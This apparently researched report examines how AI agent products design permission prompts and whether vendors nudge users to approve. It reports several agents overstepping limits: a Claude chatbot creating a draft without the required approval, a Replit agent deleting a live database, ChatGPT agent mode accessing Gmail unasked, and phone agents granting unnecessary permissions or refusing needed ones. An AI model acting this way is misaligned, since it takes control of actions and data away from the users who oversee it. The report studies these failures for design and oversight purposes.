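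France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million the following month. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. Users could refuse tracking in one step but needed two to allow it. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double consent. Apple says the prompt gives users a clear choice and that it holds itself to a higher standard than other developers, because its own advertising does not follow people across other companies' apps.

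Critics usually object that consent prompts favour "yes", but the objection to Apple's design is that its friction and wording favoured "no". The people it protected may have been grateful. Without a test against a neutral screen, it is unclear whether the design was also a dark pattern.

### The designer's interest in both directions

A platform that designs a prompt for someone else's request has one less reason to favour "yes". Chrome's quiet prompts are the clearest example. Websites wanted permission to send notifications, users complained about being asked, and Google chose a design that reduced grants. In the profit model, the websites had the larger v, while Google had more to lose from annoying users. A website designing its own prompt would have had little reason to choose the crossed-out bell.

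The platform's own business still affects the outcome. In April 2025 Google announced that it would not give Chrome users a separate prompt about third-party cookies, which its advertising business also uses. The UK government's *Summary of testing of Google Privacy Sandbox proposals* records that Google's original plan to remove those cookies had raised competition concerns, so self-interest is not the only possible explanation. An outsider can nearly always find some interest that fits Google's or Apple's design after the fact, so such a fit is weak evidence of motive.

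The grant rates also don't isolate the effect of who designed the prompt, because a notification, a camera and an advertising cookie are different requests, and people would answer them differently even on identical screens. Chrome's experiments randomised the design of a prompt but not who designed it. A clean test would have the requester and an independent party each design a prompt for the same request, then randomly assign people to one of the two. Apple's two advertising prompts come closest, since Apple designed both and each benefits a different party, but they cover different uses of data and users weren't randomly assigned to them.

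## How AI agent products ask for approval

Vendors design most of their agents' approval prompts themselves, and three audits from 2026 examined these prompts. The audits describe products and include no experiments on users, so they show which designs exist but not how much those designs change how often users grant approval.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five products in late May and early June 2026. The Anthropic products were the Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works on the user's files. The OpenAI products were the coding agent Codex, ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT in agent mode, which operates a remote browser. If a product let users grant permissions, the researchers gave it access to a test mailbox or folder and set it a task that needed the access, such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated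 the task under each available setting, then withdrew the access and checked whether the agent could still do the task. When a result was unexpected, they repeated the test in a fresh session.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 products using public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports as of April 2026. They found that 15 ask for the user's approval while the agent is working, 16 let users limit which files, tools or networks the agent can reach, and 14 let users write rules for it. An audit based on documentation can miss what a product actually does and goes out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues report that no product relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Anthropic had already released a preview of automated review in March, and by late November its coding agent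 used it from the start of most sessions.

Zhang and Wang surveyed 18 web agents, which are AI agents that act through websites, in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, a paper presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. As Michael and Roesner summarise it, users often couldn't grant narrow permissions, options for withdrawing a permission were missing or deceptive, and the permission that took effect could differ from the one the user chose on screen. Michael and Roesner found similar problems in their own tests.

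### Three prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Many people run it in a terminal, a window for typed commands. Anthropic documents each option in Claude Code's approval prompts, which makes them easy to examine, but one vendor's prompts can't show what is typical. The details here are from late November 2026.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs most commands. If Claude is about to run a project's tests, the prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command ("npm test") and the question "Do you want to proceed?", followed by four options.

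| Option | What it allows | How long it lasts | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | This command | Once | Not applicable |
| "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" | "npm test" with any additions after it | All future sessions in the same project | Remove the saved rule in the "/permissions" menu |
| "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | This command, plus later actions that automated review lets through | The rest of the session | Switch mode with Shift+Tab |
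| "No" | Nothing | This request | Not applicable |

In its description of the prompt, Anthropic doesn't say which option starts highlighted. Esc cancels the request. Pressing Tab on "Yes" or "No" opens a comment field, and Enter then submits the answer. Some prompts don't include the option to switch to auto mode, Anthropic's name for automated review. For example, Anthropic omits it when the user has written a rule that requires the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt.

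Claude Code shows a second kind of prompt when Claude has written a plan and needs approval to start on it. The options are "Yes, and use auto mode", "Yes, manually approve edits" and "No, keep planning". Elsewhere, Shift+Tab switches between permission modes, but here it approves the plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, users who want to leave planning without approving should press Esc first.

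The third prompt appears in auto mode the first time Claude tries to use its file tools on something outside the project's folders. The documentation lists four answers:

- "Yes, and keep allowing any reads outside the working directories"
- "No, and block reads outside the working directories from now on"
- "No, and ask again next time"
- "Yes, but ask again next time"

This is the most even-handed of the three prompts, because users can approve or refuse either once or lastingly. A lasting refusal is harder to reverse than a lasting approval, though. To reverse a refusal, a user has to remove the block from every settings file that contains it and restart each running session. She can remove a saved permission for a command while Claude is working, and the change applies from Claude's next action.

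### What the agent may do before anyone answers

An agent's starting permission mode is often a more important default than anything on the prompt itself, because in some modes few prompts appear.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the Codex agent has no network access by default and runs on the user's computer inside a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. The sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project, and an approval policy determines when it must ask before acting. Commands that the sandbox permits run without review, so the user sees fewer prompts without granting any new permissions. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that a similar sandbox reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

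A sandbox protects only the systems that an agent can't reach from inside it. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to the live system. If that configuration also let the agent act without approval, a better-designed approval button would not have prevented the deletion.

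Of the products in the walkthroughs, ChatGPT's agent mode gave users the least chance to approve or deny its actions. Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for its remote browser and no way to approve or deny what it did there. It accessed Gmail without asking, although the same company's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission. An auditor who checked only the design of buttons would have found no fault with agent mode, because it had no approval prompt.

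Their most troubling result concerned the Claude chatbot, which had three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Creating email drafts was set to "Needs approval", but Claude created one without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. Asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the researchers' instructions. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what happened inside the product, but the log independently confirms that Claude skipped the prompt. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

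Skipping that prompt probably did little harm, because the user had asked for a draft, which can be deleted before anyone else reads it. But according to the label, Claude was supposed to ask, and the only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it. A user who wanted to decide each time had no setting that guaranteed it. Anthropic may have changed this since, and the test doesn't show how often Claude skipped prompts for riskier actions.

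Some approval prompts default to refusal. If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete something critical, such as the user's home folder, it shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown, even in auto mode. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and tells Claude what to do instead. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three such prompts go unanswered, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately. By contrast, some American websites treat closing a cookie banner as acceptance.

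### The order of the answers and the cost of "no"

Three of the four options on Claude Code's command prompt grant the request, and "No" comes last. On the plan prompt, two of the three options approve the plan, and the first also hands later decisions to automated review. A tip about auto mode also appears above the command, which makes that choice more prominent. Neither prompt is neutral by the definition used for cookie banners.

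But neither prompt uses obstruction, since both show "No" on the first screen, at the same level as the other answers. The order of the buttons had little effect on cookie banners in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, but that result may not apply to a programmer choosing from a list with the keyboard. People who answer the same prompt many times may learn where "Yes" is and stop reading the rest, or they may know the options so well that their order no longer matters.

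If a Claude Code user selects "No" without a comment in the main conversation, Claude Code stops work and waits for new instructions. If she adds a comment, Claude receives it as the reason for the denial and continues. A user who refuses must therefore either explain herself or accept an interruption, while one who selects "Yes" does neither. This difference has a practical purpose, since an agent that can't do a task one way needs instructions on whether to look for another.

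The narrowest approval is also tiring. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking Claude Code to reorganise a program's login system, which could produce dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command and request to an outside service. They describe this as typical but didn't count prompts in real sessions. A vendor can reduce the burden only by asking less often or bundling decisions. ChatGPT's chat mode did neither. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve its actions in advance, so it had no standing approvals to push users toward, but users also got no relief from the prompts.

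Users can also approve an action by accident. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field of a prompt about a file approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. A user typing a reason for refusing could apparently have granted permission this way. Anthropic has since changed Shift+Tab so that it only closes the field.

### Prompts that explain very little

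A user can't judge a request without knowing what the agent is about to do. Wang and colleagues found that the default prompts in Manus, a general-purpose agent, and in ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to outside services, amounted to little more than "Allow this action?", which in their view left users essentially guessing. The researchers worked from documentation, so the live prompts may have shown more in some cases.

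Other products provide more information. Claude Code displays the command, which is useful to a programmer but means little to someone who has never used a terminal. Google's Gemini CLI includes an explanation of the risk in its requests for expanded permissions. Claude Code shows the old and new text of changed files side by side or line by line, and the coding agent Devin does the same when it submits finished work for review. Users therefore tend to get the most information about edits and plans. Prompts for single commands, the most common kind, typically give the user one line.

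An uneasy user might refuse a request she doesn't understand, so a vague prompt doesn't necessarily nudge people toward "yes". In Elbitar's experiment with mock-up phone apps, people granted more requests when the app gave a reason. Better explanations would also raise the grant rate for agents if their users responded the same way, but nobody in these audits tested this. The problem with the near-empty prompts is that the vendor can learn little from either answer about what the user wanted.

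### Standing grants and how to withdraw them

The most common approval prompt among the products Wang and colleagues examined offered a choice between yes and no, with an option to remember the answer. Each remembered "yes" lets the agent do more without asking. The researchers call the result "scope creep" and found that most products let permissions grow during a session but had no comparable way to shrink them.

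Products differ in how long they remember approvals. Claude Code keeps approvals for commands and web domains permanently within a project, but approvals to change files expire at the end of the session, a difference already documented in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* in May 2026. Choosing "don't ask again" for several commands joined together can save up to five separate rules. The wording can also be confusing, because "don't ask again" on a prompt grants permission, while the "dontAsk" permission mode refuses everything that would otherwise have needed a prompt.

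The audits disagree about how easily users can take permissions back. Wang and colleagues state that only OpenClaw and the administrator settings of the coding tool Cursor support any narrowing of permissions. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents generally let users change permissions over time. The second view fits Claude Code better, since its "/permissions" menu lists the rules and the file each one comes from, and the user can delete a rule in the middle of a task. In their own appendix, Wang and colleagues also mention that users can narrow Claude Code's access by editing its settings, but they add that users rarely do this.

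In both accounts, standing permission is easier to grant than to withdraw. The product offers it when the user wants to get on with her work, but to withdraw it she has to remember that it exists and open a menu. The GDPR requires consent to be as easy to withdraw as to give. Although that rule wasn't written for permissions such as running "npm test", a reminder would come closer to its standard than a menu does, and a menu is better than nothing.

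Claude Cowork had no such menu for folders when Michael and Roesner tested it. Once users had let it read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't withdraw that access within the app. The prompt's warning implied that starting a new task would end the permission. New sessions did start without it, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and regained their access when users reopened them. As far as the researchers could determine, the only lasting ways to revoke access were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstall the app.

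This is the clearest case in the audits of permission being much easier to give than to withdraw. It is more serious than the order of the buttons, because even a user who later realises her mistake can't fully correct it. The practical danger is limited because an old session does nothing until someone reopens it.

### Designs that make granting harder

Anthropic gives Claude Code's riskiest setting an alarming name. The mode, which skips nearly all approval prompts, is called "bypassPermissions", and the command that starts it contains the words "dangerously skip permissions". A user can switch to it during a session only if she enabled it when she started that session. The first time she enables it, a dialog asks her to accept responsibility for what happens without permission checks, and Claude Code closes if she declines. Once she accepts, later sessions skip the dialog. The name and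 the dialog probably deter some people, though neither audit measured this. The dialog also benefits Anthropic because it puts on record that the user took responsibility.

Claude Code also limits some standing permissions. It offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that choice would allow. For some commands that can launch other programs, users can't approve the whole family at once. During auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions that the user granted earlier, such as one covering every command, and restores them afterward.

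Anthropic's advice on writing these rules has become stricter. In May, an example configuration in its documentation included "git * main", a rule with a wildcard in the middle, without a warning. (Git tracks versions of code, and the asterisk stands for any text.) According to the newer documentation, such a rule also covers an option that makes Git run another program, and Claude Code now displays a warning at startup if such a rule is present. Anthropic recommends putting the asterisk after the specific command, so that "git log *" lets the agent read a project's history without also allowing every other Git command. This guidance helps people who read the documentation, but presumably not those who only answer prompts.

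Codex also had automated review, but Michael and Roesner found that it was off by default and that users could turn it on or off at any time with a visible setting. It applied to the whole session, so users couldn't choose it for only some tools. OpenAI notes in *Auto-review* that Codex still needs permission directly from the user to operate other apps on the computer. OpenAI also publishes the reviewer's policy, so users can see what the reviewer is supposed to block, and lets them change it.

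OpenAI uses a separate agent for this review because, according to its alignment blog, the agent doing the task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Anthropic's auto mode was likewise opt-in at launch, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At that time, Claude Code still asked about every file change and command by default. A cautious default is therefore poor evidence that the same setting will be the default six months later.

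Researchers have proposed ways to ask less often without granting more access. RTBAS, a system that Wang and colleagues discuss, requests approval only for actions it classifies as risky. In its developers' tests, it stopped all the targeted attacks while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%, but no product in the April sample had adopted it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes granting permission in stages. The user first lets the agent explore within set limits, the agent uses what it finds to make a plan within those limits, and any further access needs a separate request. The hotel agent, for example, could begin by searching for messages from one hotel, and would have to ask again before opening the rest of the mailbox. Each approval then grants less access, but users see more prompts if the first limits are too tight.

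### Why these designs don't reveal a motive

Each feature that favours granting has at least one innocent explanation. A prompt may have three versions of "yes" because permission can last for different lengths of time, while most people need only one kind of "no". Cowork's missing menu may simply have been unfinished. The chatbot may have skipped the approval for a draft because someone at Anthropic wanted to spare users a pointless question. The same features would also suit a vendor that wanted users to grant as much as possible, and the audits don't show which explanation is right.

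The cautious designs are no better as evidence of good motives, since a customer's deleted database is also bad for business.

Evidence of intent would have to come from inside a company, such as messages in which managers rejected a clearer prompt because it lowered the grant rate, or a series of tests in which the company kept the version with the most approvals. The FTC's complaint against Amazon contained allegations of the first kind. Neither Michael and Roesner nor Wang and colleagues had access to such material, and neither accuses a vendor of steering users on purpose. Michael and Roesner argue that frequent prompts create an appearance of control while automated decisions reduce users' real control, which could be true whatever the vendor intended.

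Research on agent security has also rarely considered that the vendor's interests may differ from the user's. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers, alongside the commercial products. Most of the proposed systems were designed to contain an agent that makes mistakes or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email. Only one, GAAP, treated the company that provides the agent as a possible adversary, and it was designed to keep private data away from the company's servers, not to prevent approval prompts that nudge users to accept.

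## How users respond to agents' approval prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These figures leave out much of what the agent does, because 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all approval prompts.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets Claude run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, lets Claude do almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Apart from such rules, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a command.

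### What a 97% grant rate can mean

A grant rate of 97% could mean that nearly all the requests were fine. It could also mean that users have stopped reading the prompts, or that the design steers them toward approval, since three of the four options in Claude Code's command-approval prompt grant the request.

The grant rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Suppose two programmers each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of which would do damage. The first reads every prompt, refuses the 10 harmful commands, and refuses 20 harmless ones because she wants the work done another way. The second doesn't read the prompts. She approves all 10 harmful commands and refuses 30 others only because she has changed her mind about the task. Both have a grant rate of 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, and measuring the effect of the design requires comparing the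 prompt with a second version. Anthropic published neither kind of data for its ordinary users.

Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users click through by reflex, and cites the rejected plans as a sign that they consider other requests more carefully. The comparison does show that Claude Code users refuse requests when they have a reason to. But even careful users would probably reject more plans than commands, because a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a single command, and the refusal option for plans, "No, keep planning", just continues the discussion.

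*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. The rate may have risen since then, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also ran a test in which it knew which request was harmful. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

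The testers blocked dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated review, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers approved 86% of requests they should have refused, which is good evidence that safe requests don't fully explain high grant rates. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habit, but it compares different testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when that command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

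The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not damage anything they cared about, and some may have approved it for that reason. Anthropic commissioned the test and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so a low score for human reviewers suited its argument. All the testers apparently saw ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show whether a different layout would have helped.

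Anthropic's data from real use show a difference in the same direction but are harder to interpret. The company used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

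*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. It counted the user's review, or the lack of it, as one of the causes in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information (some reports involved both). People are more likely to report a serious problem than a session where nothing went wrong, so these numbers don't show how often approval fails.

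### The reasons people give

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviewees often blamed the number of prompts. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one said. Another often approved without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. Familiarity also affected one interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests again and again.

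However, some quick approvals are reasonable. In the survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. About three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, which seems inconsistent with the finding that testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. People may overestimate how careful they are, or the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers, partly through their own contacts, and did not observe anyone answering a prompt.

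A refusal can also seem pointless. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Users often want an agent to look for a permitted alternative, but if they can't tell whether it has done that or ignored the refusal, they have less reason to refuse next time.

Users sometimes give an agent standing permission just to get rid of its prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always allow" to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read them carefully. After trying an alternative in which each approval covered only similar requests within set limits, 15 of the 16 preferred it to the ordinary prompts. The researchers designed the alternative themselves and the sample was very small, but the answers suggest that choosing "Always allow"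 is poor evidence that a user wants the agent to have lasting access.

Code review provides a longer record of repeated approval. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 pieces of code submitted by AI agents. It reports that reviewers approved more of the code over time and scrutinized it less. The agents' code may have improved over the same months, which would justify some of the rise in approval. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from approving a command in the middle of a job.

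None of the reasons Salerno and colleagues report concerns the prompt's layout. This is weak evidence that layout has no effect, since people may not know that a button's position influenced them.

### Rules that users write in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people protect themselves better by deciding in advance what an agent may do. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

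One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had selected for review, which included all 7 unrequested ones. The third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

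People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on every action and 53.9% for those with automated review. After adjustment, the rule-writing group was 20.1 percentage points below the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points below the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

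The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions came back as prompts. Participants then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% and 46.1% in the other two groups. Part of this difference arose because participants who wrote "never" rules didn't see the prompts they would probably have refused. But this selection effect can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because its 39.6% block rate includes everything that "never" rules stopped.

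Yan could not determine why these participants approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already taken precautions. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so how protected people felt did not reliably indicate how much they blocked.

The experiment also doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. Participants with automated review answered 10 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked slightly less than those who decided on everything. That difference could be due to chance, and a session of about 11 minutes may be too short to cause fatigue.

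Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more people only for the group with rules. Among participants recruited before that change, the gap between the group with rules and the group that decided every time was 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create the result. But nobody's money or messages were at stake. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the gap.

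### More information on the prompt

Some harmful approval requests look harmless on their own. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is correct, but several steps earlier the agent copied the full invoice rows into that file.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built and tested prompts for this problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They split 80 unpaid volunteers evenly among four screens, and each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

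| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

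Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

Better information lowered the overall grant rate here, from 73% with the shortest prompt to 55% with the last one. In Elbitar's experiment with phone apps, giving a reason raised the grant rate. The two results are compatible because Elbitar's participants learned why an app needed something, while these volunteers often learned that the agent was about to break an instruction. A vendor therefore can't tell whether a prompt is informative just by checking if more people say yes.

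People refused harmful requests much more often in the two academic studies than in Anthropic's. With the shortest prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of them, and Yan's participants refused about 60% of unrequested actions when they decided on every action. Anthropic's professional testers refused 14%. One likely reason is that harmful requests were rarer in Anthropic's test, which had only one per session. They made up half of the decisions in one academic study and 7 of 18 in the other. Someone who has approved 50 routine commands has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous. The tasks and participants also differed greatly, so we can't be sure that frequency explains the gap.

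### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied the default, the prominence of a button or the friction of refusing. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomises any of these on an agent's approval prompt and measures how people respond, although vendors may have run such tests privately. The lack of published experiments is the main gap between the evidence on cookie banners and claims about agents. Some banner designs changed people's answers by 20 points or more. Expecting a similar effect on approval prompts is an inference. The effect could be smaller because users want the agent to finish, or larger because they answer so many prompts.

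The closest experiments studied decisions other than approving an agent's actions. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) randomly assigned students to accept or reject AI writing suggestions and either justify each decision or give no reason. Having to give a reason added the same work to accepting as to rejecting, so it didn't favour either answer. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people found chatbots with added friction more demanding than ordinary ChatGPT.

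A direct test could use the same structure as *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, with eight versions of a prompt that combine three features:

- **Default:** "Always allow" has keyboard focus when the prompt appears, or no answer does.
- **Prominence:** "Always allow" is a bright colour, or all the buttons look alike.
- **Friction:** a user who presses "Deny" has to type a reason before the agent continues, or the agent continues straight away without the denied action.

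The wording and the available answers would be the same in every version. Each participant would see only one version, because people who answer dozens of prompts carry habits from one to the next. Most requests would be necessary for the task, a few would go beyond it, and one late in the session would be plainly harmful. The researchers would measure the grant rate separately for each kind of request and record how often people chose a standing grant. The separate rates would show whether a design mostly saved time, by increasing approval only of necessary requests, or put users at risk by also increasing approval of harmful ones.

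Routine requests leave almost no room for a higher grant rate, so the experiment should also include versions that favour refusal.

Smaller effects take more people to detect. Suppose 40% of people approve an unrequested action with the neutral prompt, as in Yan's first group, and each person sees one such action. By a standard calculation, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% needs about 1,500 people with the feature and 1,500 without it. It could test all three features on the same 3,000 people, because half of them would see each one. Detecting a 20-point effect would take fewer than 200 people. Anthropic's test had 1,053, so a vendor could run an experiment on this scale.

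### When an agent answers for its user

When an agent operates a phone or browser, it may answer other companies' consent prompts itself, so the user sometimes never sees them. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "invisible consent" for consent that an agent gives when the user has no real chance to notice or intervene.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) measured how phone agents handle permission prompts. In 1,072 trials, the researchers gave four models 67 ordinary tasks, such as setting an alarm, and interrupted each task with an Android-style prompt. Some prompts asked for a permission that the task needed, while others asked for an unnecessary one, such as microphone access for a clock app so that the user could stop alarms by voice.

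GPT-5 granted 25.6% of the unnecessary permissions, Doubao 26.8%, Qwen 56.1% and Gemini 69.2%. The prompts did not hide the option to refuse or use deceptive text, so the agents granted too much even without a dark pattern. The right answer depends partly on the user's preferences, since some users would like to stop an alarm by voice. The researchers think an agent should refuse or ask in such cases, because the user hasn't authorised it to decide.

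The agents seemed to judge requests by whether the app matched the task. In one comparison, the calendar app asked for access to contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. The agents granted this request 6 of 41 times while playing music, but 43 of 56 times while working in the calendar. In another comparison, agents working in the calendar granted a request 26 of 32 times when it came from the calendar app, but never when the same request came from a music app.

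Instructions reduced unnecessary grants, but they could also make agents refuse permissions they needed. When the researchers told the agents to check whether the task required the permission, Gemini granted 22.7% of unnecessary permissions, down from 69.2%, and still granted 94% of necessary ones. GPT-5 granted only 2.6% of unnecessary permissions, but the share of necessary permissions it granted fell from 67.6% to 34.9%. Stricter step-by-step instructions nearly eliminated unnecessary grants in all four models, but the agents then refused about half or more of the permissions they needed. The study covered five apps and one agent framework, and the researchers inserted the prompts themselves.

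Other experiments suggest that defaults strongly influence agents. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents chose between two products. Without a nudge, they would have picked each one half the time on average. When one was preselected, they chose it about 92% of the time, or 86% when they reasoned more. These were shopping decisions, and agents may respond differently to permission requests.

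*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns, with one task per pattern. Four agents left a preselected box ticked, even though two of them had noticed it. The other two agents, both commercial products, stopped to ask the user. None of the six fell for a design that made one option more prominent.

The researchers also tested 22 people on the same sites. Only a third of those working alone avoided the preselected box, compared with 80% of those supervising a recording of an agent. The agent may account for part of the difference, because the researchers had picked the most cautious of the six agents. Participants who were supervising also tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and they noticed fewer dark patterns overall. Each percentage is based on only about a dozen people.

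Obstruction may also lead agents to accept. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models on a cookie banner that blocked the page, with "Accept all" on the first screen and the option to refuse on a separate settings page. The agents accepted in 28 of 30 trials and never opened the settings. But they never accepted a banner with sensational, contradictory text, so they did not simply press whatever cleared the page. The experiment had no neutral banner for comparison. The models in this experiment and the one by Tang and colleagues date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

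The researchers who tested the phone agents suggest separating the decision about a permission from the task itself as a possible remedy, but they have not tried it. Anthropic's auto mode works in a similar way, but its 89% success rate was measured on plainly dangerous commands, and an unnecessary microphone permission is harder to recognise as a problem.

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that would answer routine consent prompts according to users' preferences and pass unclear or risky ones to them. Users could review the agent's decisions afterwards. They would see fewer prompts, but the remaining ones would be the hardest to judge, and the agent's developer would still design them.

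## Whether agent vendors profit from designing for approval

A company that sells an AI agent has a commercial reason to nudge users toward "yes" if four things are true:

- The vendor earns more when its agent does more work or reaches more data.
- The design of an approval prompt can raise the grant rate.
- The vendor controls that design and can measure its effect.
- When a user grants something harmful, part of the cost falls on people other than the vendor.

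The profit model for cookie banners would then apply to agents too, since the vendor would gain from each extra permission users grant and pay only part of the expected cost.

### Whether a vendor earns more when its agent does more

When Anthropic announced that automated review would become Claude Code's default, it wrote that working without interruptions makes its newer models "more practical to leave running for hours on large tasks". While an agent waits for the user to answer a prompt, it does no work, and a vendor that charges by usage earns nothing from it.

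How much the vendor gains depends on how it charges. Developers who build on a vendor's models through its programming interface (API) usually pay by the token, a small unit of text, so more work by the agent immediately brings in more money. Subscribers usually pay a fixed monthly fee for use up to a limit, so extra work uses the vendor's computing time without raising that month's revenue.

Suppose, with invented prices, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and her agent works for 40 hours, at a computing cost of 30 cents an hour. The vendor keeps $8. If fewer prompts let the agent work for 50 hours, the vendor keeps $5. The change pays off only if the average subscriber stays at least 60% longer, or if enough subscribers move to a more expensive plan. If a customer instead pays 50 cents an hour, the extra ten hours add $2 to the vendor's profit.

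Anthropic changed the default for its subscription plans first and left API customers for later. A company looking for quick usage revenue would have started with API customers. But this order doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because subscribers who reach their limits may upgrade, and a growing company may care more about winning customers than about short-term margins.

The value of access to more data is harder to estimate. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, argues in *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* that agents could help companies set prices according to what they know about each buyer, but this is a warning rather than a measurement. Access to a mailbox benefits the vendor beyond the user's task only if the vendor can also use the contents, for example to train models or sell advertising. A vendor that took a commission on purchases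 would gain more directly, since it would earn money from every approved purchase.

### What vendors can measure, and who pays for a bad "yes"

The claim that design raises grants rests on evidence from other consent prompts, mainly cookie banners, so applying it to agents is an inference.

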